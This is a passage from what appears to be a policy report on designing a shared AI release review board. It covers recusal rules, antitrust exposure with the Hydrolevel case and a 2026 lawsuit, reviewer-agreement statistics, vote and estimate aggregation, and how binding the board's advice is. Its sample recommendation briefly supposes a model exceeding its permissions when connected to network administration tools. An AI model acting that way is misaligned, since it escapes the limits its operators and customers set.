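Pham-Kanter's results suggest whom to leave out. Suppose one of the three funded members receives money only from the applicant, while the other two have grants from several developers. The first withdraws. Of the two members who want access, one has a request pending with the applicant and also withdraws. The other has made no request and agrees not to make one for a year.

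| Member's position | Members | Part in the case | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tie | 5 | Can write reviews and vote | 5 |
| Works for the applicant | 1 | Answers questions | 0 |
| Works for a rival | 4 | Can comment in writing on public material | 0 |
| Funding from the applicant alone | 1 | Recused | 0 |
| Funding from several developers | 2 | Disclose and vote | 2 |
| Request for access pending | 1 | Recused | 0 |
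| Might want access later | 1 | Discloses and votes | 1 |
| Total | 15 | | 8 |

Three members with ties can still decide a close vote. If the five members without ties split three to two against the release and the other three favour it, the board votes five to three in favour, even though most members without ties opposed it. The chair should count the votes twice, once with all eight members and once with only the five without ties, and recommend approval only if it has a majority both times. Lurie's team retrospectively applied much the same test to the FDA's votes.

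The five members with no tie should write the reviews, because the rest of the board relies on these reviews. A blind draw of three reviewers from the board of 15 would have only about a 2 per cent chance of selecting three members without ties, since only ten of the 455 possible groups meet that condition.

The graded rule barely meets the quorum here, because eight members can vote and eight are required, so one illness would stop the vote. The main problem is that a third of the seats belong to company employees, who can hardly ever vote. If those five people were non-voting advisers, the board would have ten voting members and could set its quorum at six. The five members without ties would then need only one other member to reach it. When too few members qualify even under the graded rule, the chair should call on a reserve list, since relaxing the rule for one difficult case would make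 every later recusal look optional.

### What competition law forbids

The four employees of rivals also create a legal problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts judge agreements between competitors in two main ways. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output are normally illegal "per se", which means that courts condemn them without hearing any justification, because such agreements nearly always do harm. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their actual benefits for competition against their harms.

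The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states all enforce the law, but businesses and individuals bring most of the cases, so a friendly administration cannot protect a board from being sued.

A shared board could break this law in two ways. Members from rival companies could use the board to keep a competitor's product off the market, or the developers could use it to agree that none of them will release anything for a while.

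### The committee chair who answered his own letter

Members of an engineering committee did the first of these in 1971, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982). The society (ASME) was a nonprofit with more than 90,000 members that relied heavily on volunteers to write its safety codes. The codes were advisory, but 46 states had adopted the one for boilers.

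One part of that code covered a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low, to prevent an explosion. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel, a newer company, sold a version with a short time delay, so that bubbling water would not trigger it by mistake. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won over an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and colleagues from his company met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who was an executive at an insurance company. The insurer's controlling owner bought McDonnell & Miller within the year. James, his colleagues and Hardin drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. Another McDonnell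 & Miller executive signed it.

ASME's staff followed their usual routine and passed the letter to Hardin, so he answered a question he had helped write. By calling his answer unofficial, he avoided having to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. He wrote that with a time delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. This was misleading, because a manufacturer could place the device high enough to cut off the fuel in time despite the delay. An ASME employee signed the answer without checking it and sent it out on ASME letterhead. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then told customers that Hydrolevel's product did not meet the code.

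Hydrolevel complained, and in June 1972, about 14 months after the first letter, ASME wrote that the code did not prohibit time delays. Customers remained wary. ASME investigated, failed to discover James's part in the letter and commended him for his forthright conduct. His part became public when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, but before the trial it had to sell everything except the lawsuit for salvage value.

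Hoke (2011), in *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior*, reports that McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and the insurer for $75,000. ASME continued the case, arguing that it was not responsible for volunteers who had acted without its authority. The Supreme Court ruled against it by six votes to three. It held that ASME was liable because James and Hardin had appeared to speak for it and had used its reputation, even if they had acted only for their own companies. The majority reasoned that an organisation is best placed to stop people abusing its name, and that a more lenient rule would reward it for not looking for such abuse. Hoke puts the final judgment against ASME at $4.5 million.

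A release review board would share most of the features that failed to protect ASME. Like ASME, it would be a nonprofit that gave advice and relied on part-time outside experts. A new board's opinion would have less influence than a code adopted by 46 states, so a biased opinion would do less damage. But the board's founder wants customers to take it seriously, and the more they do, the more a biased review could harm a developer.

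Successful plaintiffs can normally recover three times their loss. A developer that lost $10 million because of a corrupt review could win $30 million, more than 60 times what the 30 members in the earlier example would earn in a year.

### Protection for standards bodies and joint research

Congress has reduced these risks for some kinds of cooperation. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures and standards bodies. A venture or standards body that notifies the Justice Department and the FTC can limit damages to the plaintiff's actual loss, so the $30 million above would become $10 million. It may also recover its legal fees if it wins.

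A release board would not fit easily into either category. The Act defines a standards body as one that develops voluntary standards through an open and balanced process with a right of appeal, and it also covers checking products against those standards. A board that published its criteria and reviewed each release against them would have a reasonable case for protection, and a stronger one than a board that simply gave its opinion. The Act protects the standards body, not the companies that take part in it.

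The protection for joint research covers testing and exchanging technical findings. As Felstead points out, it excludes agreements that restrict how a participant markets or supplies its products. A joint study of a model's behaviour would probably qualify, but an agreement to delay the model's launch would not.

Felstead also examines four ways, proposed by Alaga and Schuett, to pause AI development after a model fails a safety test. A company that pauses on its own makes no agreement and runs little legal risk, and one that pauses because a law requires it is safe. A contract between developers to pause together might be illegal per se. In the fourth, each developer separately hires the same auditor and promises to pause if the auditor reports that its own model or anyone else's has failed.

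That common auditor is the closest of the four to a shared board. Felstead thinks the arrangement could still amount to an agreement to restrict output, because one company's failed test would hold back another company's product. An independent auditor and objective tests that left no room for discretion would help persuade a court to apply the rule of reason. A release board is safer in one respect, since its advice concerns only the applicant's model. But it exists mainly to judge questions that tests do not settle, so it could not claim to lack discretion.

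### The antitrust dispute of 2026

This area of law became a public controversy on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the four named plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable.

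Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to an agreement between the companies, not to a company slowing down on its own or asking the government for regulation or an exemption. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described the pressure not to slow down alone and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

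Public statements of support are weak evidence of an agreement between companies, since executives can welcome the same essay without promising one another anything. A shared board would create much stronger evidence through its minutes, its contracts and the votes of one company's employees on another company's launch date.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and, in his essay, asked the government to help such discussions along, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain kinds of safety conversation. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. The two positions are compatible if Altman meant testing and sharing results and Amodei meant agreeing on the pace of development.

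The government has shown little enthusiasm for giving AI companies an antitrust exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports one attempt in Congress to create one. But Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* describes the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, as doubting the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking exemptions that would let them agree to limit development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October the administration was calling their request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by established companies to keep out competitors.

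In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published a survey of competition experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The Chamber asked them whether the law should treat an agreement between AI companies to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The published summary does not give the number of respondents, and the Chamber chose the panel, so the results are a selection of informed opinions and cannot measure the profession's views.

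One respondent objected to a board's likely defence, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. The respondent reads the case as arguably preventing agencies and courts from excusing a loss of competition because it makes people safer. On that reading, a board could not defend a joint delay by showing that the model was hazardous. It would do better to argue that its reviews help competition, for example by giving customers reliable information about products they can't examine themselves.

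The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that they were still working on an update. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, had asked the agencies in May to cover AI safety and security. Felstead favours a law modelled on the exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks, and cites a draft that would protect exchanges of information or assistance to reduce the risks of frontier models. Such a law would make it safer to show a board confidential test results, though it might not protect an agreement to delay a product.

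### Designing the board to lower the legal risk

In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, a September commentary, the lawyer Miller argues that developers can already do more joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. How much of that work a board can do depends on its rules.

The most important rule is that developers make no promises to one another. Each should sign its own contract with the board and decide about its own releases, and no developer's duties should depend on another's test results. Even with separate contracts, a court may still find a single agreement if each company signed on the understanding that its rivals would do the same. A joint promise to obey the board would make the board much more effective but also much easier to attack in court. A law requiring developers to obey the board would avoid this problem, but the White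 House accord of September 2026 would not, because it is voluntary.

Other rules follow from the Hydrolevel case and from the limits of the statutory protection:

- Employees of rival developers do not vote on a release, write reviews of it or see the confidential file.
- The file leaves out prices, customer lists and plans for later products. It gives the proposed launch date only to staff who schedule the review.
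- The board publishes its criteria in advance and applies them to every applicant, including small companies that have never paid into the fund.
- Nobody answers a question they helped to write. At least two members without ties approve anything that goes out in the board's name, and the board issues no unofficial opinions.
- A developer can appeal to members who did not take part in the first review. If the board finds a mistake, it corrects it within days and tells everyone who received the original.
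- Developers do not agree among themselves to shun a company that refuses review. A customer may decide on its own to buy only reviewed models.

A competition lawyer should attend any meeting at which employees of two developers are present, and stop the discussion if it turns to when either company will launch. The university or charity that founds the board would also be wise to make it a separate legal entity, so that a judgment against the board would not fall directly on the founder. That protection weakens if the board sends its letters on the founder's letterhead.

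Before its first case, the board can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Several of the Chamber's experts recommended this route, and one stressed that the agencies would have to answer promptly. A favourable letter would make it easier to recruit developers. However, private plaintiffs could still sue, and a later administration could take a different view. The letter would cover only the plan the board had described, so a founder who later wanted to make recommendations binding would have to ask again.

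## How the chair turns reviews into a recommendation

Once a board has found reviewers without disqualifying ties, its chair has to turn their opinions into one recommendation. Liang and colleagues gave chairs this job but did not say what to do when reviewers disagree, which the record of scientific reviewing suggests will happen often.

### How far expert reviewers agree

The NeurIPS conference has twice measured disagreement by sending the same papers to two separate committees. The chairs of the 2014 conference did this with about a tenth of its submissions and later analysed the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021). The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers, or 26 per cent. Both accepted 22 papers and both rejected 101. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted.

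The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, when Liang was one of its four programme chairs. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23 per cent. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same overall rate, would have disagreed on 35 per cent. The other committee would again have rejected about half of the accepted papers, but it would have accepted only 15 per cent of the rejected ones. On 24 papers, the two committees unanimously reached opposite decisions.

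NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of its submissions, so acceptance was rarer than rejection and harder to repeat. A release board may well approve most of its files, as Stanford's ethics panel did. Rejection would then be the rarer outcome, so a rejected developer could reasonably suspect that three other reviewers would have approved the release.

Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to differences of opinion. After correcting for harsh and generous reviewers, they found that about half of the variation in scores came from qualities that reviewers saw in common, and the other half from each reviewer's own view of the paper. In 2021 the organisers asked the committees' chairs about papers on which the two committees had disagreed. The chairs called the paper borderline in 48 per cent of their answers, stood by their own committee's decision in 45 per cent, and thought the other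 committee had been right in only 7 per cent.

Some disagreements were more serious, because one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. The organisers accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. They rejected four papers for this reason, all of which could have been accepted if the organisers had simply averaged the scores.

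The conference's ethics flags are closer to the work of a release board. One set of committees flagged 23 of the 882 papers and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only three. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of less than one paper, so the flags were not purely random, but each set of committees still missed most of the papers the other flagged. Beygelzimer and colleagues attributed the low overlap to reviewers' uncertainty about what they were supposed to flag.

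Grant reviewers meet and talk, as a release board would. For *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) recruited 42 scientists who had reviewed for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The scientists formed four panels, which drew on the same pool of 25 real applications. In each panel, three reviewers scored an application in writing, discussed it with the others and then scored it again.

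*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. The members of each panel had persuaded one another, but the four panels had moved in different directions. This happened partly because panellists challenged one another's use of the scoring scale, for instance by telling a reviewer that the written comments were harsher than the score, so each panel developed its own idea of what a good score meant.

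The same group's next paper, *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed. According to UW–Madison, where the project was based, the reviewers' scores could not distinguish between the applications left after the weaker ones were eliminated.

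Erosheva, Martinková and Lee point out in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability* that the study included only good applications, all of which eventually won funding. When applications differ little in quality, small differences of opinion account for most of the variation in scores. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications, using 72 biomedical applications of every quality, each with three reviewers. They estimated a reliability of 0.37 for a single reviewer, but when they kept only the best fifth, the estimate could fall to zero.

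Large developers' files will probably all look competent, so a board that reviews launches should expect a result closer to the pessimistic figure. Requests from research teams will probably vary more in quality, so reviewers should find them easier to tell apart.

*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among groups of experts, nearly always three, who reviewed proposals for European research fellowships and then met to reach a consensus. This seems to contradict the American results, but agreement is a different measure from reliability. If every proposal is good and every reviewer gives it a high mark, the reviewers agree almost perfectly, but their scores are little help in telling which proposal is better.

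### What a panel of three can and cannot do

The average of several reviews is more reliable than a single review. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* independent reviewers as *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the reliability of one reviewer. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 412 scientists review 48 NIH applications. They estimated that three reviewers give a reliability of about 0.2 and that reaching even 0.5 takes 12. Their applications had also all eventually won funding. The table applies the formula to their result and to the estimate by Erosheva and colleagues.

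| Reviewers | Reliability, good applications only | Reliability, applications of every quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

Researchers often treat a reliability of 0.75 as good. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found average reliabilities between 0.50 and 0.65.

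Three reviewers are enough to catch a plainly bad file. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the 2014 conference was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* reports a similar pattern in grant reviewing. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81 to 82 per cent of the weaker applications but only 33 to 35 per cent of the top ones, and pairs with more expertise did no better.

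The outcome is much harder to predict for a borderline release. Suppose that 60 per cent of all qualified reviewers would approve it. A random panel of three then approves it 65 per cent of the time, and two such panels reach opposite results 46 per cent of the time. Adding two reviewers to each panel only reduces this to 43 per cent, because qualified reviewers as a whole are divided.

Adding reviewers makes a board more likely to find serious flaws. If each reviewer independently has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a particular flaw, three reviewers all miss it 34 per cent of the time and five miss it 17 per cent of the time. A board should therefore use three reviewers for a research request and five for a general launch or the publication of weights. When three reviewers split two to one on a research request, the chair can add two more, who write their reviews without seeing the first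 three reviews.

Reviewers can agree with each other and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence note that two committees could agree perfectly by both accepting the papers with the most references. If a board's reviewers always agree, the board may have chosen people who are too similar.

### The procedure, step by step

For a launch with a two-week deadline, the review could run as follows:

1. Day 1: the chair draws five eligible reviewers at random and checks that the group has the mix of knowledge the case needs.
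2. By day 9: each reviewer sends in a written judgement before seeing anyone else's. It includes an estimate of the risk, a vote on each condition for approval, reasons, and the finding that would change the reviewer's mind.
3. Day 9: the chair lists the points of disagreement and marks each one as a question of fact or of values.
4. Days 10 and 11: the chair sends the developer one list of questions. The developer answers in writing, and every reviewer gets the same answers.
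5. Day 12: the reviewers discuss the case, starting with the points on which they differ most, and then vote again in secret.
6. Day 13: the chair drafts a summary and a recommendation. Reviewers check the summary, and those who disagree with the recommendation write a dissent.
7. Day 14: the board sends the recommendation to the developer.

Reviewers write down their judgements before the discussion because of what happened in the NIH panels. A chair who records opinions only after the discussion will see a panel that mostly agrees and may mistake this for strong evidence. With votes from before and after, the chair can report, for example, that five reviewers were split three to two at first and later agreed unanimously, and say which argument changed their minds.

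NIH panels also have the three assigned reviewers announce their final scores, and expect the other members to stay between the lowest and the highest. Members may go outside that range, but they have to say so in front of the group. A release board should not copy this custom, because it discourages the dissent that a safety review needs.

The chair can decide how to handle a disagreement by working out whether it is about facts or values. Suppose two reviewers both put the chance of serious harm at 2 per cent, but one would accept up to 5 per cent and the other only 1 per cent. More tests will not resolve their disagreement. If they both accept up to 5 per cent but estimate the risk at 2 and 20 per cent, a test might. The chair should give extra weight to a member who knows the subject, such as a virologist, on questions of fact but not on questions of values.

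Asking reviewers precise questions also helps. Hesselberg and colleagues found that only 3.1 per cent of the variation in disagreement came from stable tendencies of particular reviewers, so a chair would gain little by removing those who often disagree. They expect clearer criteria and more structured forms to help more, but only modestly. Asking "Does this raise ethical concerns?" risks the confusion seen at NeurIPS. Reviewers can more easily give consistent answers to "Could a customer use this model to screen job applicants, and did the developer test it for that?"

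### Majority, quorum and abstention

A quorum is the smallest number of members who must take part for the vote to count. A majority can mean more than half of the votes cast, of the members present or of the whole board. The differences between these majorities matter most when members abstain. If nine members attend and four vote to approve, three vote against and two abstain, the release has a majority of the seven votes cast but not of the nine members present.

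*How to design an AI ethics board* warns that a high quorum or a high majority can bias a board towards inaction. Inaction by an advisory board favours the developer, which can release the model without a recommendation and truthfully say that the board did not object. A regulator's inaction, by contrast, keeps the product off the market. The board therefore needs a rule for failed votes. The simplest is that the board approves a release only if a majority of the members present support it, and otherwise says publicly that it has not approved the release. Ties, and in effect abstentions, then count against the release.

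Meta's Oversight Board also counts the majority among members present. It allows no proxy votes and does not let members abstain when they deliberate on cases. The ban on proxies suits a release board, because a member who missed the discussion has not heard the developer's answers. The ban on abstention goes too far when a case turns on technical evidence that a member cannot assess. A release board could instead let members abstain if they give a reason in writing. Recusal is separate from abstention, and recused members count towards neither the majority nor the quorum.

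If five reviewers write the reviews and make the recommendation themselves, all five should vote. If one falls ill, the chair calls in a substitute from the reserve list. A larger board that votes as a whole could set its quorum at just over half of its voting members.

### When to defer

A chair should recommend deferring when specific missing evidence could change the result and the developer can supply it within a reasonable time. If no likely finding would change the result, the chair should recommend rejection. The written judgements make this choice fairly easy, because each reviewer has already named the finding that would change their mind. If three of five opponents name the same test, the board should ask for it, but no test will help if they object to the purpose of the release.

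A recommendation to defer should name the missing evidence, the result that would satisfy the board and a deadline. Without these, a chair may be tempted to defer as an inoffensive way to refuse or to avoid a decision. If the developer sends nothing by the deadline, the deferral becomes a rejection. If the developer sends what the board asked for, the same reviewers have to decide within a week and may not add new demands unless the evidence reveals a new problem.

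### When the reasons point one way and the result another

Even with clear rules for counting votes, the outcome can depend on what the members vote on. Suppose the board approves a release only if the risk is acceptable (P) and no narrower form of access would serve the purpose (Q). The board follows the 2022 rule and includes the developer among the three reviewers.

| Reviewer | P: the risk is acceptable | Q: no narrower access would serve | Approve? |
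|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's reviewer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second reviewer | Yes | No | No |
| Third reviewer | No | Yes | No |
| All three | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |
| Without the developer's reviewer | Tied, 1 to 1 | Tied, 1 to 1 | No, 2 to 0 |

If the chair takes a vote on each of the two conditions, both pass and the board recommends approval. If the chair instead asks each reviewer whether to approve, the board recommends rejection, even though no reviewer has been inconsistent. A chair who could choose the method after reading the reviews could therefore decide the recommendation.

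Majority votes on separate questions can contradict the majority's verdict, a problem philosophers call the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, illustrate it with three judges deciding whether a defendant is liable, which requires both a valid contract and a breach. A majority finds that the contract was valid and a majority finds that the defendant broke it, yet a majority finds the defendant not liable. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can accept every consistent combination of opinions, give all members equal weight, treat every question the same way and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers, so a board has to give up one of these requirements.

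When the developer's reviewer leaves, the two methods no longer disagree. Neither condition has a majority and both remaining reviewers would reject, so the release fails either way. If an independent reviewer takes the empty seat, the methods disagree again only when that person says yes to both conditions, because otherwise at least one condition fails. The reviewer most likely to say yes to both is the one who works for the applicant, so the 2022 rule would have put the person most likely to cause this disagreement on every panel.

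In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List compares the two methods, which he calls premise-based and conclusion-based, by how often they reach the right answer. In one of his examples, people judge each condition correctly 65 per cent of the time, independently of one another. If both conditions are true, such a person recognises this only 42 per cent of the time (0.65 × 0.65). The table applies these figures to three reviewers.

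| What is actually true | Approval when voting on each condition | Approval when voting on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 52 per cent | 38 per cent |
| Only one holds | 20 per cent | 13 per cent |
| Neither holds | 8 per cent | 4 per cent |

Voting on each condition separately approves more releases that deserve it than voting on the release as a whole, but also more that don't. List shows that in very large groups of people who are only somewhat more likely to be right than wrong about each condition, voting on each condition becomes almost perfectly accurate, while voting on the release as a whole rejects nearly everything. A panel of three gets only a small part of that benefit. List's result also depends on people judging the two conditions independently, and a reviewer who dislikes a release will probably doubt both.

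Voting on each condition also gives reviewers a reason to answer tactically. The second reviewer opposes the release but can see that it will pass. If that reviewer falsely answered no to P as well, P would fail by two to one and the release would not be approved. Written judgements that nobody can see in advance make this harder, though a clever reviewer could still guess how the others will answer.

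The board has to decide whether to vote on the result or on each condition before it sees the file. For a launch or the publication of weights, where a wrong approval does more harm than a wrong refusal, it should vote on the result and still record the vote on each condition. Whenever a majority supports approval, a majority also supports each of the two conditions, so the board can always give its reasons for approving a release. For weights, it could require four votes out of five. List makes the same point about criminal trials, where juries often need more than a simple majority because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake. For a research request that the developer can cut off at any time, a wrong refusal may do more harm than a wrong approval, and the board could reasonably vote on each condition instead.

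When both conditions pass but the release still fails, a bare "reject" makes no use of what the reviewers have said. The second reviewer thinks the model is safe enough but fewer people need it. The third accepts that the purpose needs full access but finds the risk too high. The chair should put a narrower release to a vote, such as API access instead of published weights. The second reviewer would probably support it, and the third might too if it lowered the risk enough.

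### Five estimates and one limit

Probabilities raise a similar problem. Suppose a developer wants to launch a model that carries out tasks on a customer's computer network. The board allows at most a 5 per cent chance of serious harm in the first year, with "serious harm" defined in the file. The five reviewers estimate the chance at 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 30 per cent.

The chair could take the median (the middle estimate) or the mean. A third method, popular among forecasters, is the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 30 per cent becomes 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. The chair multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root, which is about 0.030, and converts that back into a probability.

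| Method | Result | Within the 5 per cent limit? | Result if the highest estimate were 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2 per cent | Yes | 2 per cent |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.9 per cent | Yes | 3.7 per cent |
| Mean | 7.7 per cent | No | 13.7 per cent |

The choice of method determines whether the release passes. The last column shows that doubling the most worried reviewer's estimate nearly doubles the mean but doesn't change the median.

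Forecasters disagree about which method is best. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 1 per cent from one expert and 10 per cent from another and has no idea which to trust. The mean is 5.5 per cent and the geometric mean of the odds is about 3.2 per cent, so the two results would fall on opposite sides of a 5 per cent limit here too. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, the mean is the correct answer. If both are making rough guesses from the same evidence, there is a stronger case for the other methods, because one wild guess should have less influence on the result.

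The mean also gives each reviewer nearly a veto. If four reviewers estimate 1 per cent, the fifth can push the mean over the limit by giving any estimate above 21 per cent. Under the median, three reviewers would have to be above the limit. But then a lone reviewer who had found the one serious flaw, like the NeurIPS committees that spotted an error the others had missed, could not push the result over the limit.

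So before combining anything, the chair should find out why one estimate is so far from the rest. There are several possible reasons:

- The reviewer answered a different question, for instance by estimating the risk over ten years or with the safeguards removed. The reviewer corrects the estimate and the problem goes away.
- The reviewer saw something the others did not, such as a transcript in the secure reading room. The others should look at it and then estimate again.
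- The reviewer knows a field that the others do not. The chair can ask a second specialist, who has not seen the first estimate, to check the argument.
- The reviewer has a general feeling that such models are dangerous but can't describe how the harm would happen. The estimate stays in the record, and the chair has no particular reason to let it decide the case.

The chair should ask the reviewer who said 0.5 per cent the same questions. An estimate that is far too low can do more damage than one that is too high, and it attracts less attention because it hardly moves the mean. The two reviewers should each write a paragraph on how harm could happen, or why it could not, and all five should then give new estimates in private. In this example, the release passes even under the mean if the highest estimate falls to 16.5 per cent or below and the others don't change.

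After that, the board applies the method it fixed in its rules. The median is a reasonable choice for a launch that the developer can withdraw. The mean is better for published weights, since nobody can undo the release if the worried reviewer turns out to be right. In both cases the recommendation should list every estimate, because readers who see only "2 per cent" can't tell that one of five experts said 30 per cent.

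### The chair's discretion and its checks

Even under these rules, the chair has a lot of discretion. They group the objections, choose which questions go to the developer, run the discussion and word the summary. The same review could be summarized as "one reviewer raised a concern about network access" or as "the board's only security specialist expects the model to break into customers' systems."

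The rules for counting votes and combining estimates are the first check on the chair, as long as the board publishes them before the file arrives and changes them only between cases. The chair should also neither vote on the release nor review it, because a chair who has already argued for one side is likely to consider the other side's points less fairly.

A second chair can check the first chair's work. The Hydrolevel case, in which a committee chairman answered his own letter, shows the danger of leaving a reply to one official. The second chair should read the reviews and list the main points before seeing the first chair's draft, because few chairs at NeurIPS preferred the other committee's decision once their own had decided. If the draft leaves out something on the second chair's list, the two chairs have to resolve the difference or publish both versions.

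Reviewers then have a day to confirm that the summary represents their own review fairly. They can confirm this even if they oppose the recommendation. If a reviewer objects to a sentence and the chairs will not change it, the summary includes the reviewer's own wording. This prevents a reviewer from blocking the summary and a chair from softening a criticism.

On its form, NeurIPS asked the chair responsible for a paper to explain how the reviews, the authors' response and the discussion led to the decision, and to justify any decision that the reviews did not clearly support. This is a useful rule, but a release board can be stricter. Its chair should have no power to depart from the vote, only to add a signed note of disagreement.

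Anyone who voted against the recommendation may publish a dissent of up to 200 words with it. Members who fear for their careers may leave it unsigned, but the board should always publish the number of votes on each side. A dissent gives the developer's directors, its customers and the press specific points to ask about. It also makes the majority more careful, because their reasons will appear next to the dissenters' arguments. However, a developer looking for an excuse can quote whichever side suits it.

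A language model could help check the draft summary by listing every objection in the five reviews that the summary leaves out or weakens. The second chair could then compare that list with their own. Nobody has tried this on a real release review, because no shared release board has yet run. A board could easily test it by running a model on its first ten closed cases and counting how many omissions it finds that people missed, and how many it reports wrongly. The model should run on the board's own machines, because the reviews quote confidential material. It should not come from the applicant or, ideally, from one of its rivals. It should not write the first draft, because busy chairs tend to keep the wording they are given.

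### A model recommendation

In the second example, suppose the 30 per cent estimate came from the security specialist, who explained it and did not lower it. The median is still within the limit, but the explanation exposed a gap in the developer's tests, and four reviewers now want that gap filled before the launch. The recommendation could read:

> The recommendation is to defer the general launch of version 4.1 for 21 days. Four reviewers voted to defer and one to approve. The board's limit is a 5 per cent chance of serious harm in the first year, and the reviewers estimated 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 30 per cent. The median, which the board's rules use for launches through an API, is 2 per cent, and the mean is 7.7 per cent. The security specialist, who gave the highest estimate, expects the model to exceed its permissions when customers connect it to network administration tools. The developer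 tested it only without such tools. The developer should run the test in the annex and send the board all transcripts. The four reviewers who voted to defer will approve if the model stays within its permissions in all 200 trials. Existing test customers can keep their access. The dissenting reviewer would approve now because the developer can withdraw the model within hours. All five reviewers confirm that this summary represents their reviews fairly.

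## Who makes the final decision and what can limit it

Under the 2022 proposal, the developer makes the final decision after the chair sends the recommendation. The only restraint is that the wider community would hear if the developer overrode it. A founder can negotiate for stronger limits. The table lists six arrangements from weakest to strongest.

| Design | What makes the developer comply | What the developer can still do | Why developers resist it |
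|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice | The quality of the argument | Ignore it without anyone knowing | They rarely do, apart from the time a review takes |
| Published advice | Pressure from customers, staff, shareholders and the press | Release the model and say nothing | An objection can hurt sales, and lawyers can quote it if harm follows |
| Comply or explain | A duty, under a contract or a law, to publish reasons | Release the model with a weak explanation | Written reasons commit the company and may reveal its plans |
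| Power to delay | A contract or the company's own rules | Wait, then release the model unchanged | Rivals can launch in the meantime |
| Veto that directors can override | The company's own rules | Persuade the directors to vote for release | Managers lose control of the launch, and directors have to answer for it |
| Decision binding by contract | A court, if the board sues | Break the contract and pay | Outsiders gain control over the company's main product |

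Reviewers are probably most frank when they advise in private, because they can call a test worthless without embarrassing anyone publicly. But the developer can then announce that it consulted outside experts without disclosing that they objected. A board that advises in private should bar the developer from mentioning the review unless the developer publishes the whole recommendation.

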